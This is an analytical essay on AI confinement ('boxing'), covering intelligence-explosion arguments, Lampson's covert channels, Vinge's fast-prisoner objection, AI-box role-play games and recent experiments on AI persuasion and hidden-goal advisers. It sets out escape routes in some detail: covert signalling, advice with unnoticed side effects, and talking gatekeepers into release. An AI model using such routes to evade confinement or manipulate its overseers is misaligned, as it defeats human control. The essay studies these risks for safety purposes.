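# Whether confining AI can delay an intelligence explosion long enough for people to use superintelligence safely

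## What the claim says and what it requires

In AI safety, confinement means restricting an AI to an environment where it can exchange only authorised information with the outside. A simple case would be a program on a computer with no network connection, whose operators type questions and read the answers on a single screen. Some writers call this boxing or containment, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. Computer security researchers took up the idea in the 1970s for ordinary programs that might leak their users' data, and people worried about very capable machines later borrowed it.

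In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligent AI more securely. He writes in the abstract that the protocol "might delay potential negative effect from the technological singularity" while letting humanity benefit from the superintelligence. "Singularity" is another name for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one. With "leakproofing," Yampolskiy was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had imagined such an explosion taking place inside a sealed simulated world.

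### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The case for expecting an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

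Good had been developing this idea for some years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) then sketched a route. The first step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce a baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

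*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) states the argument for an intelligence explosion as explicit premises. It uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is Chalmers's term for superintelligence, which is more loosely defined as an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. By "soon after" Chalmers meant within decades, which was deliberately cautious, and he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. Every premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such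 as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but others have disputed this. A machine that can improve itself may still gain less from each round of improvement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, saw the return on reinvested intelligence as the open issue and illustrated it with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. If k is below 1, the process dies out. For example, if an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w), feeding the improvement back in gives log(w + log(w)), which is barely larger, and later rounds add almost nothing. A k slightly above 1 gives compound growth like that of the world economy. An explosion requires a k well above 1 and quick returns.

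For anyone hoping to gain time, how quickly the returns arrive matters as much as their size. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came late. This was slow enough for Enrico Fermi to watch the instruments and shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k and no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He adds that uranium is not intelligent and that the comparison proves nothing about AI. Chalmers's "speed explosion" also shows why timing matters. If machines need two years of their own working time to double their speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Without physical limits, all the doublings would fit into four years.

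In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the AI either rewrites its own software or buys (or steals) access to far more hardware. Confinement would cut off the extra hardware but need not stop the rewriting. "Delay" can therefore mean either that a box slows the explosion itself, by denying the AI the means to grow, or that the explosion continues but the box contains its effects. Yampolskiy's abstract mentions only delaying the negative effect, which is compatible with both meanings.

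### What an AI can do and what it wants

Good's 1965 paper called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only on condition that it was docile enough to explain to people how they could control it. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end the quotation before this condition. James Barrat drew attention to the missing words in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and took them to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine unless it told them.

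Docility could come from the outside or from the inside. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, sets out a division that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made between capability control, which restricts what an AI can do whatever it wants, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Cutting an AI off from the internet is capability control, and so is putting it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Giving an AI the goal of maximising human happiness is motivation selection, and a risky piece of it, since the AI might decide that the efficient course is to end all life and simulate the happiness instead. Confinement belongs to capability control. (Haider uses "containment" for safeguards of both sorts, so the impossibility in the title covers a good deal more than boxes.)

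Alignment, unlike confinement, means making an AI's own aims agree with what people want. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines it slightly differently, counting a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Taken literally, that would include an AI that behaves well only because confinement leaves it no alternative. Such an AI is confined but its aims are not aligned, so it could stop behaving well once someone lets it out.

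Babcock and colleagues accept that an aligned AI, one that had learned human values and helped its makers find and fix its faults, would not need containment. But they think developers are very unlikely to get those properties right at the first attempt, so they want containment for testing early versions that may be dangerous. On Bostrom's view, as summarised by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), people must have at least one of these safeguards, alignment or containment, in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

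### Three versions of the claim

Yampolskiy claims fairly little. He says that the environment would be "more secure" than those proposed earlier, and only that the protocol "might" delay an intelligence explosion. Other people have wanted more from confinement, or less, so the same evidence can refute one version of the claim but not another.

The strongest version of the claim is that confinement can be the main and permanent solution, with people building a superintelligence, keeping it confined for good and using it from outside. It is hard to find anyone who goes that far. *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest. It argues that isolation should take priority over alignment as an immediate strategy, because isolation is a clear engineering goal and helps even when it is incomplete, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic.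 But the post says incomplete isolation helps because it "buys time", and it still supports further alignment research.

Yampolskiy argues for a second version of the claim, in which confinement is a way to gain time. In *The AI containment problem* (2022), he called long-term, secure confinement of AI unlikely but hoped that the confinement protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field's proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and put confinement among the most promising for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred approaches such as value learning, in which an AI learns what people value. Babcock and colleagues hold much the same position. They say that containment is "not a long-term solution" and that the time it gains is for testing and developing AIs that are safer by design.

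The claim also has a modest version, in which confinement is one safeguard among several. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, considers confinement a poor solution on its own but expects that, as an additional measure, it could stop some AIs that turn on their makers. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument about oracles, confined AIs that only answer questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he concedes that oracles are not particularly safe but argues that they are safer than AIs free to act, and that people can add further precautions.

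If a confined AI escapes after five years, whether confinement failed depends on its purpose. If it was meant to last, it failed. If it was meant to gain time, it may have succeeded, provided five years were enough to find something better. If it was one safeguard among several, the outcome depends on whether the others worked where it didn't.

### Five conditions for success

Yampolskiy's version works only if five conditions all hold. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. The lasting version needs the first four to hold indefinitely but doesn't need the fifth. The modest version needs only that a box stops some failures that nothing else would have stopped.

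The claim requires the confinement to hold, even against escape routes its designers didn't anticipate. A school can collect every phone before an exam, but two candidates can still share answers through an agreed code of coughs, and another may talk the invigilator into leaving the room. Confined AIs might similarly signal to each other covertly or persuade their overseers to relax the restrictions, and a superintelligence would probably be better at finding such routes than a teenager.

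People can benefit from a confined AI only if its useful output reaches them. Haider reports Bostrom's concern that complete isolation could mean giving up what the AI has to offer, while an AI might exploit even a minimal channel. The second condition therefore conflicts with the first, because people must guard every channel they open for their own benefit.

That output has to be safe to act on. A confined AI can still do harm through people who follow its advice, and they may not be able to tell whether the advice is good. A driver, for example, can read every line of a mechanic's estimate and still not know whether the car needs a new gearbox. The dangers Armstrong lists for an oracle are of this kind. People may fall into a trap in its answers, be manipulated by it, or come to depend on it.

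The claim also requires that nobody else run a comparable system unconfined during the delay. Sotala and Yampolskiy, writing about regulation, think that even one nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. In a 1962 essay, Good proposed that there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, for fear that several would come into conflict. Good's 1965 paper opened by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat later found, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Unless other developers agree to be careful too, a careful developer can count on a delay no longer than its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer able to build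 a comparable system.

People have to use the time gained to find a lasting solution before the confined AI escapes or someone else has a comparable AI that isn't confined. A confined AI whose answers were both useful and safe might shorten the search, which is close to what Good meant by a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Without such answers, researchers would have to find the solution on their own.

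The permanent solution hoped for in the 2022 essay may not exist. In a later paper on whether AI is controllable at all, Yampolskiy judged that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control is probably not enough in most cases. *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette*, which he co-wrote, goes further and argues that AIs cannot be controlled once they can improve their own abilities. If so, confinement could still postpone the harm, and people would have any benefits they got from the machine in the meantime, but no permanent solution would follow.

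## Confining programs and Vinge's objection, 1973 to 1993

In the early 1970s, several people often shared one computer, and some of the programs on it belonged to outsiders who charged for their use. Anyone who ran such a program on private data, such as a payroll, had to trust that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how to remove the need for that trust. He called the user the customer and the program the service.

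A service can harm its customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data. Lampson saw no general technical way to prevent bad work except certifying the program. But bad work at least produces incorrect outputs that the customer can use to claim compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson was more hopeful about preventing leaks by technical means, which he called the confinement problem. The service must be unable to send information to anyone except the customer who called it. A solution has to hold for any program, including one written to leak, though it may prevent some programs from working.

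### Lampson's rules and channels

Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing from one run to the next. Otherwise it could store the customer's data and pass it to its owner on a later run. If a program is memoryless, total isolation, in which it calls no other program, would be enough to stop leaks. Lampson called this "quite impractical" because ordinary programs depend on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files and divides the machine's time among users. His looser rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must also be confined. The customer then has to trust the supervisor, which has to block every path by which data could leak.

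Lampson sorted these paths into three types. Storage channels are places such as files, where the service writes something and another program reads it later. Legitimate channels carry information by design. The bill is one, since the owner must receive a copy, and the service could hide data in the amount. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service could work the computer harder at some moments than at others, and a program belonging to its owner could read the message in how much the machine slowed down. (In a 2022 essay, Yampolskiy credits Lampson with only the legitimate and covert types, and leaves out the memoryless condition.)

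Lampson thought a supervisor could deal with storage fairly simply, once somebody had identified all of it. For the other channels he proposed masking, a rule that the customer must determine everything the program puts into them. Customers would therefore set their own bills, and Lampson pointed out that companies already bought supplies this way. The buyer works out the price from the seller's published terms and writes it on the purchase order, and the seller can refuse. To mask a covert channel, the supervisor must also make the program's effect on the machine match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity.

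### Why covert channels are hard to rule out

A supervisor can block only the channels that its designers know about. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list included only those he had been able to think of. The two subtlest examples came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. One used the machine's load. The other used a lock designed to protect data by stopping one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read the file could still signal by opening and closing it, because an outside program could tell whether the lock was on.

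Making a covert channel noisy doesn't close it. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get a message through reliably if the program has any effect on the machine, however small. Suppose the program outside reads each one-bit signal correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In information theory, the capacity of such a channel is 1 − H(0.45), or about 0.007 bits per signal, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 35,000 signals, or about six minutes at 100 signals a second.

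Full enforcement may take a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage. The supervisor could limit how much a covert channel can carry. At one bit an hour, the same key would take nearly eleven days to get out. That would be a success for anyone using confinement to gain time, but the limit protects large secrets far better than small ones, because the answer to a yes-or-no question would still get out within the hour.

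A covert channel also needs a receiver. Lampson's service has an owner outside who wants the data and knows how to read the signal. A confined AI has no receiver by default, though another AI or a dishonest employee might become one. People who confine a superintelligence also worry less about it leaking the customer's secrets than about what its answers will lead them to do. Lampson's rules don't restrict those answers, because the customer is supposed to receive them.

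### What Drexler proposed to confine

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, credits the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler with the idea of confining superhuman machines so that people could study their outputs and use them safely. Yampolskiy's wording is close to a 1993 description by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. It fits Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, less well, since Drexler was mainly concerned there with containing replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves.

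Drexler suggested keeping replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Designers could also limit how many copies each replicator made, or make replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* later described the book's "sealed assembler lab" and explained why walls looked so promising. A researcher could fit a large laboratory into a few cubic microns. At that scale, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity can incinerate whatever is inside.

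Drexler thought that containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge", partly because they would have no intelligence. He expected it to be harder to keep people from stealing assemblers (molecular machines that build things atom by atom), since that would be "a game played against intelligent opponents". His confidence about replicators doesn't carry over to a confined superintelligence, because it would itself be an intelligent opponent.

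Drexler relied on redundancy more than on confinement to make AI trustworthy. He wanted AIs built from many parts of differing design, so that some parts could catch the errors of others, and he wanted people to have intelligent machines check one another. He expected AIs to think a million times faster than people and found this reassuring, because they would have "more time for second thoughts".

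Drexler's strategy for using containment resembles Yampolskiy's. Sealed laboratories, limited assemblers and secrecy would gain time, which the leading democracies would use to develop "active shields", automated defences that he hoped would give permanent protection. The plan needed a lead large enough to allow caution, since people who thought they might lose the race could panic. He also warned that with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

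### Vinge's million to one

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He read Drexler as proposing Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He addressed both physical confinement and rules built into the machine's mind, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

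Vinge argues that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. He doesn't extend this argument to confinement, but it seems to apply there too. A company whose AI works freely on the internet will probably get more out of it than one whose staff must read every answer before acting on it.

Against physical confinement Vinge offers a thought experiment. Imagine that you are a prisoner in your own house, with only limited data passing between you and your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge has "little doubt" that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". Those years would pass very quickly for the masters:

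| Time outside | Time inside at a million to one |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 5 minutes 16 seconds | 10 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19,000 years |

A prisoner who needed ten years to devise the advice would have it ready in about five minutes of the masters' time. Lampson's memoryless condition, though he meant it for another purpose, would help a little, because wiping the prisoner's memory after each run would stop a plan from growing across runs. But the runs would have to be extremely short, since even a ten-minute session allows 19 years of thought. To limit the prisoner to one hour of thought, the masters would have to end the session after 3.6 milliseconds.

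Vinge calls a mind of this kind, human in ability but much faster, weakly superhuman, and guesses that it would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life.

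### What speed adds

The prisoner certainly gains time to plan, and could spend some of it looking for weaknesses in the house. If Lampson was right that nobody can list every channel, there may well be some to find. Speed makes an overlooked channel more dangerous, but it doesn't create new ones, so a prisoner whose only way out really is a slot for written notes still has only that slot after 19,000 years of thinking.

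Speed also doesn't bring in new data. If a gatekeeper types to the AI at 40 words a minute throughout a 40-hour week, the AI receives 96,000 words, about the length of a novel. Spread over 19,000 years, that is five words a year. The AI might also have a large library, and could learn a great deal by thinking about it for so long, as mathematicians derive new theorems from old axioms. But it couldn't work out what the gatekeeper is afraid of, or who has the night shift, unless something in the books or messages bears on it.

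The masters in Vinge's story also seem unable to change the speed ratio, whereas people who own an AI's hardware could slow it down. At a thousand to one, a week outside is 19 years inside. They could also pause the AI while they read its latest answer, so that a month of checking gave it no extra time to think. The million-to-one disadvantage is therefore partly a choice, although a slower AI would also take longer to do useful work such as curing a disease.

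Vinge's objection is weakest against a gatekeeper who reads the advice and never acts on it. The prisoner escapes only if the masters do something, and no amount of thinking inside the house can make them do it. Perhaps a good enough message could persuade even a stubborn gatekeeper, an idea people began to test by role-play in 2002. Vinge assumes that such a message exists and that a fast human-level mind would find it. His remark about the dog counts against this. If a thousand years of canine thought would never produce a human insight, 19,000 years of human thought might never produce words that could move a person determined to refuse. A strongly superhuman mind might find them, but the house example doesn't show that, because its prisoner is only weakly superhuman.

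### When people act on the advice

Refusing all advice would make the machine useless, and on Vinge's reading Drexler wanted people to examine its results and use them. Once they do, Vinge's objection becomes much stronger. The machine's "helpful advice" reaches the customer through a legitimate channel, so in Lampson's terms it isn't a leak. The system could obey every one of Lampson's rules and the advice could still do harm. This is the problem of bad work, which Lampson set aside. He noted that the customer would at least have evidence with which to claim compensation, but compensation would be of little use if the advice had let a superintelligence escape.

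One could extend the rule of transitivity from programs to people. Anyone who received the AI's output would then have to be either trustworthy or confined with it. Trustworthy people would need to be able to tell harmful advice from good as well as be honest, because Vinge's masters free the prisoner without meaning to. Confining the recipients would be safe enough, but then nobody outside would benefit from the AI.

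For the prisoner's plan to work, the advice must be good enough for people to want it, it must have a side effect that frees the prisoner, and people must miss the side effect before they act. Speed helps the prisoner compose such advice, but whether people miss the side effect depends more on what they asked for. People can check the two prime factors of a large number in moments by multiplying them, and two numbers leave little room for a hidden plan. But no single reader could follow all of a million-line program to run a power grid. Pausing the AI gives reviewers as long as they like, but it doesn't make them any better at understanding what they read, and a review lasting years could use up the developer's lead.

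Vinge's objection therefore still applies to advice that people act on but can't check, and much of the most valuable advice might be like that. But the objection doesn't show that confinement must fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each piece of such advice has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a way out that nobody notices. After 100 pieces, the chance that at least one contained a way out is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People who acted on one piece a week would let the AI out after a little under two years on average, and people who acted on one a day would do so after a little over three months. A real AI would be more dangerous in one respect, because it could choose when to include a way out, so a long run of harmless advice would be little evidence that the next piece was safe.

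## Whether the gatekeeper can be persuaded, from 2002

Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving advice whose side effect nobody notices. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a superhuman AI could make a person want to release it, just by typing. (Chalmers also remarked that a superintelligence could talk its way out.) People told Yudkowsky that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with another player as the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether a confined AI gets more access. If the gatekeeper still refused after at least two hours, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

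### The rules and the first five games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and, for $20, against David McFadzean that July. Both let him out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and said he had followed the ones for the AI in both games.

Under these rules, the AI's player can promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story but nothing outside it, which excludes real bribes and threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it doesn't count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up but can resist in any way, including flatly refusing and dropping out of character.

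Some of the rules make the AI's task easier than it would be in a laboratory. The gatekeeper must decide without consulting anyone. The AI's player dictates the result of any test inside the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one that works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, that week passes in one line of chat. The rules also require both players to agree before either reveals anything beyond the outcome.

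People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Across all five games, the gatekeeper let the AI out three times.

### Later games

A LessWrong member called Tuxedage played the AI in January 2013 and lost. In September, Tuxedage played the AI again and won against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won every previous game and had $40 at stake. Tuxedage had changed the rules so that gatekeepers had to read and consider each message and couldn't do anything else during the game. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes the game but doesn't include the transcript. The other win in the title was as gatekeeper.

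Challengers then offered more money than Tuxedage had expected. The two highest bidders each paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 if they had released the AI, but neither released it. One game lasted two and a half hours and the other five. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage wondered whether the earlier win had come from skill or luck. By then Tuxedage had won one of four games as the AI.

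Other players have reported games in which the gatekeeper let the AI out. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a game that the AI's player won, and another account is titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

### What the games are evidence for

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) relies on them more heavily. It cites the games and their repetitions as a sign that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence.

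One game in which a determined person opens the box is enough to refute the claim that no words could make such a person do it. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated confinement and couldn't imagine being persuaded, so the games also show that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is a poor reason to expect to resist one.

These games can't show how often gatekeepers would give in. Three of Yudkowsky's five games ended in release, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. They weren't random, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Tuxedage believed in 2013 that people had played very many games and that wins for the AI were "the exception rather than the norm". *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* says the AI wins about half the time.

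The players' forecasts are not much help either. Before the two paid games, the gatekeepers put the chance of an AI win at 2 per cent and below 1 per cent, while Tuxedage put it at 90 and 85 per cent. The gatekeepers won both games, but afterwards they said that Tuxedage would beat the average person 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Both said they had come close to losing, which may explain these estimates, but Tuxedage raised the possibility that they were justifying the money they had spent.

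Secrecy makes the results harder to judge. Yudkowsky wanted it because he expected readers of a transcript to say that the argument wouldn't have worked on them, and one of pinkgothic's readers said almost exactly that. That reader may have been right. Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to something that would also work in a laboratory or only in a game. Third parties read the logs of Tuxedage's win and of one of the losses, and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Their confirmation makes fraud less likely, but it doesn't show whether what worked in the game would work in a laboratory.

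The games probably understate how motivated a real gatekeeper would be to refuse. A gatekeeper who loses the game loses a few dollars, whereas a real one might lose everything. People who pay $300 for a conversation also presumably want to engage with it, unlike a guard on a night shift. But the games also understate the AI's ability, because the AI was only a person with a few hours to spare who couldn't win by trickery. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

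At least one tester outside the games has sided with an AI. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), Lemoine came to believe while talking with the model that it was sentient, and went public. A company might choose an employee like him as a gatekeeper, though he wasn't one and his going public didn't release the model.

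### Measured persuasion by AI

Researchers have since measured how well real AI systems persuade people, and published their methods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer assigned them at random to an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

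Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
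|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses the AI's result in the coaching experiment, which was slightly better than its overall result. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

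When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who hadn't. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

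Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal for $1,500 a month, treated as a ballot question, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. This rarity explains just part of why it persuaded so little, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing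 to keep using it.

### What carries over to a trained gatekeeper

The open conversation more closely matches the situation of a gatekeeper, whose job is to talk with the AI and who can't easily avoid the subject of its release. It also shows that recognising persuasion gives limited protection. Participants rated the openly argumentative chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views.

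The covert result is reassuring about a different danger, that an AI might slowly win over the staff who use it for other work. But Velez and colleagues had told their chatbot to be restrained, and voters seldom talk about basic income. People running a confinement project would probably talk about confinement all the time, so an AI would have many more chances to persuade them.

These effect sizes don't carry over to gatekeepers. Nobody had trained the participants to resist or told them to hold their position, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. A gatekeeper whose support for releasing the AI rises from 0 to 13 out of 100 still refuses. Averages also reveal little about the most persuadable member of a large staff, who may be the only person the AI needs to persuade. All of these systems are also well short of superintelligence.

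Preparation may help gatekeepers resist. One who beat Tuxedage said there was a large chance they would have given in without Tuxedage's earlier posts about the games. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that gatekeepers should study past attempts, which the secrecy rule makes difficult. Knowledge of the subject seems to help only a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

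SoundLogic, asked some time after releasing Tuxedage, no longer stood by the decision and described having gone through something like a "let the AI out of the box phase". A gatekeeper may return to their original opinion after a few months, but by then it may be impossible to confine the AI again, so persuading them for even a minute could be enough.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because participants had to make decisions, including one about access. The 120 participants did four tasks, such as hiring a candidate or setting up a coding assistant, and in half of the tasks the AI adviser had a hidden goal. In the coding assistant task, the goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Without protection, people's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the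 time. Some would presumably have made the same decisions anyway, so the figure overstates the AI's influence, but it is still high given that people only had to refuse.

### Shorter answers, more gatekeepers and no key

Limiting how much the AI can say would make it less persuasive. Babcock and colleagues accept that restricting it to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out, but say this would "severely hamper" its usefulness. Milder limits reduce persuasion less. In the debating experiments, the AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, but it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about as much as some of the best debaters in the world. They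 changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. A gatekeeper who allows 50-word answers has therefore reduced the AI's persuasive effect by something like a third. Restricting the answers much more tightly would mean designing the AI as an oracle.

Another remedy is to require several people to agree. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, a contributor called Arenamontanus pointed out that many prisoners argue for their release and very few get out that way. Arenamontanus attributed this to prisoners facing a system, with checks on each decision and penalties for disloyal guards, which is harder to convince than a person.

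Requiring several gatekeepers to agree before the AI is released reduces the risk much more if they fail independently. Suppose one gatekeeper would give in 10 per cent of the time. If three have to agree and fail independently, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent. But if half of that 10 per cent comes from arguments that would work on anybody, the risk with three is still about 5 per cent, and adding a fourth hardly changes it. A superintelligence might be good at finding such arguments. Gatekeepers are more likely to fail independently if some of them never talk to the AI, and a mandatory wait before any release would give a gatekeeper like SoundLogic time to reconsider. Yudkowsky suggested committees as a variant for other people to try, but his own rules exclude them, so his five games don't show how a committee would do.

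The extra gatekeeper could also be an AI. Wachowiak and colleagues added a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned the user of manipulation. With the warden, advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 30.4 per cent of the time, down from 65.4 per cent. The warden also made users somewhat too suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. This is a good result for a shopper or an investor, but a gatekeeper who opened the box 30 per cent of the time would not be much use for confining an AI.

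The simplest remedy is to give the person who talks to the AI no power to release it. Another contributor to the forum thread, Decivre, observed that psychologists and therapists talk to prisoners without having the keys to their cells. Yudkowsky's rules assume that the gatekeeper has both the ability and the authority to open the box, so a release in his game doesn't count against this arrangement. A persuaded interviewer might still argue the AI's case to whoever holds the key, but the keyholder would hear it second-hand and could have standing orders to refuse.

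A project that wants only to gain time could go further and have no procedure for release at all. It needs the AI's answers, and it can switch the AI off once researchers have found something safer. Someone will always have physical access to the machine (Yudkowsky mentions a night janitor with a mobile phone), but banks and weapons laboratories have long experience with that security problem. Having no release procedure can't, however, prevent an escape like that of Vinge's prisoner, in which people free the AI by acting on its advice.

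## Chalmers's simulated worlds, 2010 to 2012

The AI in Yudkowsky's games knows it has a gatekeeper and can argue with them. Chalmers wanted to remove both advantages by raising AIs inside a simulated world and telling them nothing about the people who run it. He called the ideal version a leakproof singularity, an intelligence explosion inside a simulated world from which nothing escapes.

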